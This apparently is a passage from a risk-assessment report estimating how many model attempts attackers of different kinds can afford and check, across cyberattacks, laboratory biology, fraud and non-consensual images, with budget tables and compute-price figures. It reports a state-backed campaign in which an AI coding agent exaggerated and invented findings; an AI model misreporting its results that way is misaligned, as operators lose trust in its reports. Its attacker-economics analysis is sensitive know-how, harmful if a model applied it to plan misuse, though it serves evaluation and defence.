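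Iyengar's results for a coding agent with 32 billion parameters show the same trade-off. When the agent had one attempt at each software problem, adding an AI check reduced the share it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected good repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar's method selected a lenient check for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. An attacker who can run hundreds of attempts could use an even stricter check, if an accurate one exists.

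Ordinary software can sometimes check a model's output. *T1* (2025) proposes using software tools to check small models' answers and proves, in a simplified setting, that a more accurate filter raises the chance of choosing a right answer. Someone using a weak model therefore may not need a stronger model or an expert to check its answers, provided the task is one that software can check.

### Software flaws and live targets

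Cyber work includes many such tasks. An attacker who has a copy of a program can automatically test the model's output on it, often within seconds, at almost no cost and without anyone else knowing.

However, an attack that works on a private copy may fail on the real target. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Two attempts succeeded, but only in a test environment without some of the browser's security features. The browser's other defences would have stopped both. An attacker testing on a similarly weakened copy would have accepted two outputs that didn't work in practice.

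Some suspected flaws also need a person to judge them. Pesoli and colleagues estimate the cost of a confirmed flaw like this:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of confirmed flaws

Pesoli and colleagues' main example is a search for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser by Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. The search led to 112 reports, from which Mozilla, the browser's developer, accepted 22 vulnerabilities. That is about five reports per accepted vulnerability, although the published figures don't show that the other 90 were false alarms. If an expert earns $100 to $250 an hour and spends half an hour to two hours on each report, checking costs $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues chose these hours and wages to illustrate the calculation and did not measure them.

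The cost of checking can easily exceed the cost of running a small model. If each check costs v, on top of the cost c of each attempt, then:

cost per success ≈ (c + v) / p

Suppose each attempt costs ten cents and 1% of attempts succeed, so the average cost per success is $10. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each output, that cost rises to $5,010, and a free model would save only $10 of it. Pesoli and colleagues likewise warn that a cheaper model can raise the total cost if more of its reports are wrong.

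Pesoli and colleagues' estimates are for defenders, who have to deal with every credible report and fix what they find. An attacker can ignore most of the reports and stop at the first usable flaw, but still has to turn it into a working attack, which Pesoli and colleagues treat as a separate cost. The estimates are useful mainly because they show that human checking can cost about as much as producing the reports, even with a frontier model.

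An attacker with a live target checks the model's output by trying it on the target, and the defender may notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found the attack activity of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The chance of eventually succeeding is then at most 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, however many attempts the attacker can pay for. Detection therefore limits what a large budget can achieve, much as a faulty check does.

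Woodward and Rogoyski also describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The agent did most of the work, but it exaggerated some findings and invented others. Even a state-sponsored group using a frontier model therefore needed people to check the agent's results on live targets.

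### Laboratory work

In biology and chemistry, an attacker often has to test whether a model's advice works in a laboratory. This can take weeks, use up materials and require equipment that most people don't have. A failed experiment is also hard to interpret, because the advice may have been right but carried out badly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure. They had 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The main measure was whether people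 completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants could repeat each task as often as they liked. But Hong and colleagues did not vary how much participants used the models, so the trial can't directly show the effect of a larger inference budget. The closest evidence is a comparison of heavier and lighter users on cell culture, the only core task that enough people completed to allow one. Heavier users had somewhat higher odds of success, but the estimate was so imprecise that heavier use could have made no difference or more than doubled the odds. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

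The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allows for a single attempt at a cyber task. We therefore can't infer from the trial what someone could do by generating a thousand candidate plans and sorting them.

It does suggest that novices would find the sorting difficult. On one task, people with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The models often gave wrong answers on that task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer. More answers would not solve that problem. The participants also had advantages that a lone attacker might not, including a fully equipped laboratory and some test results within a day.

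The trial is weak evidence against modest help from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

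The results also come from frontier models in mid-2025 and may not apply to a small model released since then. They do not cover experienced scientists, who can reject many bad answers by reading them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

A trained team may be limited more by the number of physical experiments it can run than by the number of tokens it can generate. If a team can run 20 experiments and 1% of the model's proposals are right, testing proposals at random gives an 18% chance of at least one success. If a quick first check raised the share of right proposals among those tested to 17%, the same 20 experiments would give about a 97% chance, and the team would need only about 340 proposals to find 20 that pass the check. Generating a few hundred outputs could therefore help the team a great deal, but generating a million would add almost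 nothing unless the team could also make its check stricter.

That example assumes that the first check is accurate and that proposals fail independently, but neither can be relied on in biology. AI judges can make the same mistakes, and all six frontier models stopped improving early on HealthBench's medical conversations. Evidence of a reliable automatic check for a particular dangerous task would be a good reason to test that task with a much larger inference budget. Hong and colleagues tested only biology, but their result may extend to chemistry because chemistry has a similar need for laboratory work.

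### Fraud, persuasion and images

Fraudsters learn whether a message works from how people respond to it. Someone who doesn't reply may have been suspicious or busy, or may not have seen the message, so small improvements are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% response rate from a 1.2% rate would take roughly 43,000 messages of each kind, and any recipient might report the sender.

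A fraudster with many possible victims doesn't need to know in advance which message will work. If 1% of 100,000 people respond, the fraudster gets 1,000 responses, and the other 99,000 messages may have cost very little. A larger inference budget mainly lets the fraudster reach more people. Pass@k can be misleading for this kind of misuse because it would count a single response among 1,000 recipients as a success. A better measure is the response rate per person multiplied by the number of people the fraudster can reach. Repetition helps much less against one chosen victim, since a clumsy first message may put that person on guard.

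Measurements of real response rates are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing, but that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted crime is.

A person making sexual images of someone without consent can check each image immediately and in private by looking at it, so repeated attempts are useful even when most of the images are poor. An assessor who considered only written tasks would miss one of the clearest cases in which a small model's user can easily check the output.

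### How much weight a large budget deserves

An attacker profile should state which checks the attacker can carry out, as well as how much money and time they have. The number of outputs the attacker can check also limits how many attempts are worth testing. When the profile is uncertain, evaluators could score the same attempts under several checks. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this for programming, using no check, artificial checks that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and real tests of different strengths. This range matters for weak models because, if a model is right 1% of the time, a check that rejects 75% of its wrong outputs still leaves only about 4% of the accepted ones right.

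The weights in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and a new way of checking outputs could change any of them.

| Domain | Speed and cost of the check | Accuracy | Chance that others notice | Weight for a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws on a private copy | Often seconds and almost free, but hours if an expert must judge | High when a program can test the result, lower if the copy lacks the target's defences | Very low | High |
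| Attacks on a monitored network | Fast and cheap | Mixed, since models can invent results | High, and it grows with each attempt | Low for one target, higher across many |
| Biology and chemistry, novices | Slow and expensive | Low, because novices may not recognise wrong answers | Varies with the materials and equipment needed | Low, unless a reliable automatic check exists |
| Biology and chemistry, trained teams with a laboratory | Quick screening by experts, then slow experiments | Higher, but uncertain for new work | Varies with the materials and equipment needed | Moderate, up to the number of outputs the team can screen and test |
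| Fraud and persuasion | Cheap per message, but slow to give clear results | Low for any single response | Grows with the number of people contacted | High for reaching many people, low for one chosen victim |
| Sexual images of real people | Seconds and free | High, because the user can see the result | Very low until the user shares an image | High |

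## What lone actors, criminal groups and states can spend

An attacker who can check a model's outputs still needs money and time to produce them. The estimates below cover everything an attacker might spend on one operation, so only part of each sum would pay for computing. They are judgements based on past attacks and expert opinion.

| Attacker | Low | Central | High | What usually stops them spending more |
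|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor or small cell | $100, one day | $3,000, three months | $50,000, three years | Their own savings and income |
| Criminal group | $10,000, one week | $200,000, three months | $10 million, one year | The profit they expect |
| State | $1 million, three months | $10 million, one year | $1 billion, several years | Skilled staff, secrecy and better tools |

The high sums are 500 to 1,000 times the low ones, which shows how little anyone knows about these budgets. Money and time can also vary independently, so a lone actor could have $100 and three years.

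### Two scales for attackers' budgets

Zhang, who wants evaluators to match each test to a named attacker, sorts attackers into five tiers by what they can buy. Most of the evidence is past attackers' spending, adjusted to 2026 dollars. Zhang then checks the boundaries between tiers against the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment.

| Tier | Money available | Past operations in the tier |
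|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010, at most about $75 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempts to bomb German trains in 2006 and an airliner in 2009 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The September 11 attacks, about $900,000 |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by Conti, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment |
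| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin, about $69 million |

Each of the top three tiers is based mainly on a single case, and the dollar figures cover different things. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent its $69 million on an entire production programme, while the $75 figure covers one knife attack.

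The other scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND defined five classes of operation in consultation with experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes for the theft of research ideas.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
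|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
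| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The two scales share boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million, but they classify a $30,000 operation differently. Zhang puts it in the same tier as a $2,000 plot. RAND groups it with the work of ten professionals who may have $1 million, because it is too expensive for the second class. Zhang has one tier for everything above $10 million, while RAND's fifth class extends to $1 billion.

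Zhang and RAND also classify similar groups differently. Zhang puts Conti in the tier for $1 million to $10 million, but RAND gives famous criminal groups at most $1 million. Much of this gap may arise because RAND's figure is for one operation, while Zhang's example refers to Conti's campaigns. Aum Shinrikyo is harder to reconcile with RAND's classes. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in its third class, but Aum Shinrikyo spent almost seven times the limit for the fourth, which includes many of the world's intelligence agencies. Whether an attacker is a state or a terrorist group is therefore a poor guide to its budget.

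The disagreement about time matters most for small models. RAND combines money, staff and time in a single scale, so an attacker rated low on money is also rated low on time. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, and it makes some sense for thieves who have to break into a company. Zhang rates money and time separately, which suits small open-weight models better because an attacker with little money can still run one at home for months.

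### Lone actors and small cells

The best data on small attackers' spending come from research on terrorism. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Some cells consisted of one person. Oftedal added up what each cell spent on its attack, including travel, training, weapons, bomb materials, vehicles and storage.

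| Estimated cost | Cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet when the plot was stopped | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Impossible to estimate | 2 |

Oftedal's main finding is that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. That share includes three cells that had not yet spent anything. Without them and the two cells whose costs Oftedal couldn't estimate, it is 27 of 35, or 77%.

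The central estimate for a lone actor is $3,000, which is within the range that covers half of these plots and between RAND's limits for an amateur and a professional working alone. The low estimate of $100 reflects attacks with knives and other simple weapons, some of which cost only a few dollars.

The high estimate is harder to make because Oftedal recorded what the cells spent, which may be far less than they could have spent. A knife attack, for example, costs little however much the attacker has saved. Two foiled plots give some idea of larger budgets. Al-Qaeda set a limit of $50,000 for a planned attack on the American embassy in Paris in 2001. Dhiren Barot, who led a cell that plotted attacks in Britain and the United States in 2004, estimated that a bomb to spread radioactive material would cost £70,000 (about $128,000). Neither al-Qaeda nor Barot is typical of a person acting alone,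 but many people with a steady income could raise $50,000 by borrowing or selling property.

The cost of an attack may reveal little about the attackers' means. The London bombings of 2005 cost about $14,000, according to *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018) from IEMed, a research institute in Barcelona. One of the bombers left £121,000 in a bank account, according to media reports that Oftedal cites. Police reportedly concluded that the money had not come from a terrorist organisation and might have been part of a relative's tax fraud, so the bomber may not have been free to spend it.

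The gap between what an attacker spends and what it could spend can be much wider for an organisation. The German political foundation KAS (2016) reports that Islamic State needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the Middle East and took an estimated $400 million in cash when it captured Mosul. The attacks it inspired in the West were cheap and mostly funded by local petty crime. KAS found evidence of only one transfer from the Middle East to fund them, of €5,000. Most of Islamic State's money had other uses, but it could clearly have sent more.

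Oftedal's figures are also too low in some cases. They leave out food and housing, and for plots the police stopped, they cover only what the cell had already spent. Many cells relied on propaganda and training camps that larger organisations had paid for. Even for attacks that went ahead, the estimates are rough. Oftedal puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at over $20,000, while IEMed puts it at $10,000.

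Lack of money limits many small attackers. In almost a third of Oftedal's cases, the cell was short of money or its members had financial problems. Some members of the group behind the Paris embassy plot couldn't afford to travel to Afghanistan for training. But attackers with small budgets can still be dangerous. Cells that paid for everything themselves carried out 53% of their plots, compared with 21% for cells that received outside support. Oftedal suggests that the self-financed cells were harder to detect because they had no financial links to known terrorists, and that their plans were simpler.

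The sample is also selective, because Oftedal chose the 40 best-documented of 110 known cells and nobody can study cells that the authorities never noticed. All 40 were jihadist groups planning physical attacks, so their spending is only indirect evidence about someone who wants to use an AI model to write malicious software. It gives a rough idea of how much money such people can find, but little indication of how much they would spend on computing.

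### How long attackers prepare

Zhang's time tiers have boundaries at one day, one week, one month and six months. For physical attacks, the tiers are based on American terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016. About 5% of the attackers in these cases planned for less than a day and a fifth for ten days or less, while 98% finished within three years.

The quartiles of the distribution are 20, 95 and 285 days, so half of the attackers planned for more than about three months and a quarter for more than nine. Zhang also states that the middle half ranges from 20 to about 95 days, but by these quartiles it ranges from 20 to 285. Zhang's range could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that only a quarter of the attackers planned for more than 95 days.

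The central estimate of three months for a lone actor comes from this midpoint, and the high estimate of three years comes from the 98%. Both estimates could be wrong for attackers in general, because only a fifth of the cases had usable dates and long plans that never led to an attack are less likely to be recorded.

For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the security company Mandiant's data on how long intruders go undetected. In 2025 the median was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions went undetected for a week or less, and about 12% for more than six months.

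These figures are a poor guide to how long an attacker could use a small model. They leave out the time before the break-in, when an attacker would search a copy of a program for flaws or practise on a copy of the network. They also leave out intruders nobody has found yet. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced and persistent groups go undiscovered for years. A stay may also be short only because a gang locked the victim's files and announced itself to demand payment.

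The criminal group's time estimates therefore depend more on judgement. One week matches Zhang's example of a gang that wants quick money, and three months fits the "several months" in RAND's third class. A year allows for a group preparing a major campaign.

These periods include time when attackers aren't working on the plot. A person with a job might spend five hours a week on it, though a model can keep running between sessions.

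### Criminal groups and expected profit

There is much less evidence on criminal budgets than on terrorist plots. Zhang's main case is Conti, and RAND's limits come from expert judgement. Better evidence could come from criminals' own records, such as Conti's internal chats leaked in 2022, or from indictments and traces of ransom payments. Even then, a group's income would not show its budget, because a gang that takes in $50 million may pay most of it to its members and put very little into the next attack.

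The low estimate of $10,000 comes from RAND's second class, which includes capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks. The central estimate of $200,000 is within Zhang's Moderate tier, which includes the example gang of five. The top of the tier that contains Conti is $10 million.

Most groups would stop well before they ran out of money, because they want to make a profit. Suppose a victim would pay $500,000, and some extra computing would raise the chance of a successful attack by two percentage points. The extra computing is worth 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. A group that pays more than this will lose money on average, whether it has $50,000 or $50 million in the bank. In general:

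most worth spending = increase in the chance of success × payment

The limit becomes tighter as the group spends more, because each further improvement usually costs more than the last. If every doubling of the computing budget adds two percentage points, the choices look like this:

| Increase in the computing budget | Extra cost | Extra expected income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 to $5,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | Gains $7,500 |
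| $5,000 to $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Gains $5,000 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| $20,000 to $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Loses $10,000 |

If b is the gain from each doubling and V is the payment, the most profitable budget is:

best budget = b × V ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × b × V

For a payment of $500,000, a computing budget of about $14,400 is worthwhile. At the same rate of improvement, a $200,000 budget would be worthwhile only if a successful attack brought in about $6.9 million. One victim is unlikely to pay that much, but a group that finds a flaw in widely used software can attack many victims, and fourteen paying $500,000 each would be enough. The payment in the formula should therefore cover everyone the group could attack using the same flaw.

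Several things lower the limit. If only a quarter of victims pay, the $10,000 in the first example falls to $2,500. The group also has to consider other ways to spend the money. If $10,000 of stolen passwords would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, the group would buy those first.

A poor group may not be able to take even a gamble that is profitable on average. Suppose a gang with $16,000 can pay $8,000 for a 2% chance of receiving $500,000. Each attempt returns $10,000 on average, but the gang can afford only two, and both will fail 96% of the time. A richer group could keep trying until its returns approached the average. Wealth therefore still matters, mainly because it determines how many failed attempts a group can survive.

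Criminals can also misjudge their chances, since they don't know in advance how much more computing will help. An assessor could allow for this by testing at two or three times the largest budget that would be profitable. The profit limit doesn't apply to people who mainly want to cause harm, because they don't base their spending on an expected payment.

### Why money rarely limits states

States have far more money than they would need for any plausible use of a small model. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, and a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The figures for North Korea and China are hard to verify, but both countries would have ample money for computing even if the figures were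 far off.

A single operation gets only a small part of these totals. For a state, the central estimate is $10 million, the upper limit of RAND's fourth class, and the high estimate is $1 billion, the figure in the fifth class. The low estimate of $1 million assumes that the state gives an operation about the resources of a major criminal group.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class every year. At the top of that class, 100 operations would cost $1 billion and occupy 10,000 specialists for a year. The American budget for 2020 was more than three times that amount, but a government can't quickly recruit and train another 10,000 specialists.

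Staff time also limits how much a state can gain from repeated attempts. Ten specialists who each check 20 outputs a day can check 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. Producing a million outputs would help only if software could do most of the checking.

Secrecy is another constraint. A state that wants to stay inside a network for years has good reason not to make hundreds of noisy attempts to enter it, although it can still prepare on private copies of the network.

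Secrecy also makes states' behaviour hard to study. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on public cases will therefore understate how often states use advanced methods.

The full price of an attack can also overstate what a state has to spend. RAND cites an estimate that buying or developing a way to take control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that already has one can reuse it for much less. Similarly, a government with its own data centre doesn't have to rent computing for each operation.

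States also have better tools to choose from. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how much different attackers gain when a developer releases an AI model openly instead of restricting access. A state agency, an organised criminal group or another well-funded attacker might steal a comparable model, copy its abilities or use one from another country. If such an attacker finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, then after t years the average gain from the open release is:

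gain from release = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline λ is 0.95, which means an attacker waits about 13 months on average for a substitute. On that assumption, the open release provides 39% of the model's full usefulness to the attacker after one year and 15% after two. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get a similar model, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly all of its usefulness.

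These results come from a theoretical model, and Commey did not measure how quickly states find substitutes. The formula also treats a substitute as either adequate or not. Still, most states can probably get something better than a small open-weight model fairly soon, so testing a small model with $1 billion of computing would reveal little about the risk from states.

### Computing as a share of the budget

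Attackers have to pay for much more than computing. Zhang puts the cost of shared commercial laboratory space at $1,000 to $50,000, which could use up a lone actor's entire $3,000. A gang of five that pays each member $3,000 a month would spend $45,000 of its $200,000 on wages in three months. For a state operation in RAND's fourth class, $10 million is $100,000 for each of 100 people, so salaries might take almost all of the budget if it had to cover them.

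Past operations can't show what share of their budgets attackers will spend on computing, because most of these attackers had no AI model that could do useful work for them. A cyber gang that uses agents to do a hacker's job could spend much of its wage bill on computing instead. An attacker working in a laboratory could shift less of their budget, because materials and equipment would still cost the same.

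Until better data exist, an assessor could try shares of 10% and 50%. Based on the central estimates, a lone actor would then have $300 to $1,500 for computing, a criminal group $20,000 to $100,000 and a state $1 million to $5 million. The lower share is more realistic for laboratory work and the higher one for cyberattacks. For criminal groups, the assessor should also check the result against the profit limit, which may be lower.

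These sums leave out equipment that the attacker already owns, such as a gaming computer with a powerful graphics card.

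## How many attempts a given sum buys

An attacker can pay a company that hosts an open-weight model, rent graphics cards, or run a model on their own machine. The number of attempts a given sum buys depends on the price of a token, how many tokens each attempt uses and how fast the hardware processes them. Some prices rose severalfold in the summer of 2026, so every price here needs a date.

### Hosted models

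In July 2026 AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its cyber range, using developers' advertised prices. The table shows how many of those runs three budgets would buy. It also includes September prices for DeepSeek V4-Pro and a range of figures for a model under 40 billion parameters on a rented H100.

| Model and date of price | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 | Runs for $50,000 | Runs for $1 million |
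|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | $1.19 | 840 | 42,000 | 840,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, September 2026, off-peak | about $3.75 | 270 | 13,000 | 270,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, September 2026, peak | about $7.50 | 130 | 6,700 | 130,000 |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | $46 | 21 | 1,090 | 21,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, July 2026 | $85 | 11 | 590 | 11,800 |
| Model under 40 billion parameters, rented card at a 2025 price | $2.50 to $125 | 8 to 400 | 400 to 20,000 | 8,000 to 400,000 |

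AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed from these estimates.

The July figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro is already out of date. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that from 16 August a million output tokens would cost $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, up from $0.87. An agent's costs rose more steeply than the output price because most of its tokens are stored input, which is text the host has already processed and charges less for. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* now lists stored input at $0.044 per million tokens at peak hours, about twelve times the old price of $0.003625.

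The September costs in the table are based on the old prices. At those prices, 100 million tokens would have cost $0.36 if all were stored input, $43.50 if all were new input and $87 if all were output. A total of $1.19 means 98% or 99% of the tokens must have been stored input. With the same mix, 100 million tokens now cost between $3.40 and $4.10 off-peak, or between $6.80 and $8.10 at peak. An attacker with $50,000 could have bought about 84,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each in July, but could buy about 27,000 off-peak now. Only 35 of the 168 hours in a week are peak hours, so a patient attacker can mostly avoid them.

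The cost also depends on the host. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the same prices for new input and output as DeepSeek's peak rates, but lists stored input at $0.13 per million tokens. The same run would cost $15 to $17 on Doubleword. An assessor who compared only the prices for new input and output would expect it to cost the same on both hosts.

With a large budget, the host's capacity can limit the number of attempts. DeepSeek allows 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro. If each run takes 20 hours, 500 parallel runs produce 600 results a day. At that rate, the 270,000 runs that $1 million buys off-peak would take about 15 months.

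### Why token counts mislead

Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its working record at each step and rereads the whole record every time. After 100 steps the record holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 10.1 million, of which 98% are repeats. In general:

tokens processed ≈ tokens added per step × (number of steps)² ÷ 2

Doubling the number of steps an agent takes roughly quadruples the token count, until its software replaces old text with a summary. An agent that summarises early can therefore take many more steps within the same token limit than one that summarises late. A 50-million-token attempt may contain only about a million tokens of new text.

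Researchers can also put very different prices on the same run. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) estimates costs from DeepSeek's September peak rates without any discount for stored input, which gives its experiments a common standard. By that method, AISI's 100-million-token run would cost at least $132, compared with about $7.50 with the discount. Both figures are correct for their purpose, but an assessor estimating what an attacker would pay needs the lower one.

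*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the ratio between input and output prices can determine which of two tasks costs more. For example, suppose one task takes 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, while another takes 1 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. At DeepSeek's peak rates, the first costs $13.60 and the second $9.24 if all the input is new, but $0.84 and $7.96 if all the input is stored.

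Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. *Token Arena* (2026) therefore compares them by the cost of a correct answer, which is close to the cost per success. In AISI's results, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per 100 million tokens, but only about 45 times cheaper per task ($0.28 against $12.50) on tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2, by contrast, was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token but 2.5 times cheaper per solved task ($6.12 against $15.17). An assessor can avoid this problem by measuring the cost of an attempt at the dangerous task and dividing the attacker's budget by it.

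### Rented graphics cards

Renting a card lets an attacker run a small model without a host handling each request. At Wei's 2025 price, an H100 costs $4.50 an hour. Its speed depends on the model, the software and how many attempts run at once. Assuming 1,000 tokens a second, the card processes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $1.25 per million.

One card would process 2.6 billion tokens in 30 days for $3,240, enough for about 50 attempts of 50 million tokens each. An attacker who wants more attempts in the same time has to rent more cards. With $50,000, the attacker could rent about 15 cards and make about 800 attempts, and with $1 million, about 310 cards and 16,000 attempts. If the cards were half as fast, each sum would buy half as many attempts.

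These figures assume that the card processes repeated text from scratch every time, but it can keep text it has already processed in memory. If 98% of a 100-million-token run were stored text that took no time to reuse, the card would have only 2 million new tokens to process. The run would take 33 minutes and cost $2.50 instead of $125. With the same share stored, one card could finish about 2,600 attempts of 50 million tokens each in 30 days, up from 50 attempts.

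The true number is in between, because as the stored text grows, it fills the card's memory and slows the model down. A range this wide is of little use for setting a test budget, but the evaluator could narrow it in an afternoon by running the agent on the card and timing it.

At the costs Wei's team reported for its 32-billion-parameter model, a short attempt at a school hacking puzzle costs about three cents, so $1,000 would buy about 33,000 attempts of up to 20 rounds each. Many short attempts may be a more realistic way to spend money on a small model, since this one gained much more from repeated attempts than from longer ones.

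### A machine the attacker owns

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a consumer graphics card costing about $2,500 can run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter from early 2026. The estimate concerns general performance and may overstate how well these models handle long hacking tasks, but it gives a rough price for a card that can run a capable small model.

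Suppose such a card is a fifth as fast as the rented H100, and the computer uses 500 watts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. In 30 days it would process about 520 million tokens for $72 of electricity. That is enough for ten attempts of 50 million tokens at $7 each if the card processes everything from scratch, or about 500 attempts at 14 cents each if 98% of the text is stored and takes no time to process.

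Buying the card would become cheaper than renting one after a little over four months of continuous use. Someone who already owns one could make between 31 and about 1,600 attempts in three months for about $220 of electricity. An assessor should add these to the attempts the person's money would buy.

### Stolen and free computing

Some attackers don't pay for their computing. They might use a hijacked cloud account, someone else's account with a model provider, an employer's machines or free credit. The number of attempts then depends less on the attacker's wealth than on how long the access lasts before someone notices the activity or the bill.

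An assessor can value this computing at market prices and add it to the attacker's budget. If a hijacked account ran up $10,000 in charges before its owner stopped it, the thief would have had about 2,700 off-peak runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or 117 with Claude Opus. For a lone actor with $1,000, the assessor would then test with a budget of $11,000. The $10,000 is an illustration, and a real assessment should take the figure from records of such losses.

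Stolen computing power probably matters more for large models than for small ones. Commey notes that a release that needs a lot of computing power is useful only if the attacker also has the hardware. A small model runs on a card that people can buy legally. Stealing computing power would let the attacker make more attempts at once, but it would also risk detection.

### How fast prices are falling

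Published estimates of the yearly fall in prices range from 7% to several hundredfold. They differ so much mainly because researchers follow different prices.

The price per token at a given level of performance has fallen fastest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In the underlying study, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

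*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark and found a slower fall than Epoch AI did. Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper gives three reasons for the difference: newer models use more tokens per answer, which a price per token leaves out; its data start later; and it includes many more models.

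Their results also varied with the level of performance. On a set of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. If small models mostly perform at the lower levels, assuming a tenfold annual fall may overstate how quickly their prices drop.

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with a report that counts the number of tokens used as well as their price. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example, the cost of answering a science question fell from $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in about a year and a half. The decline slows with time, from an average of 66% a quarter when models first reach a level of performance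 (about 75-fold a year) to 32% a quarter two years later (about 5-fold a year).

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes that the 13-fold figure assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model, which real users don't do. An attacker with a narrow task might come closer to doing so than a company, but would still have to check whether each new model could do the task.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied advertised prices across the market instead of following the cheapest model. The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (plausible range 10% to 59%). The fall came entirely from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year.

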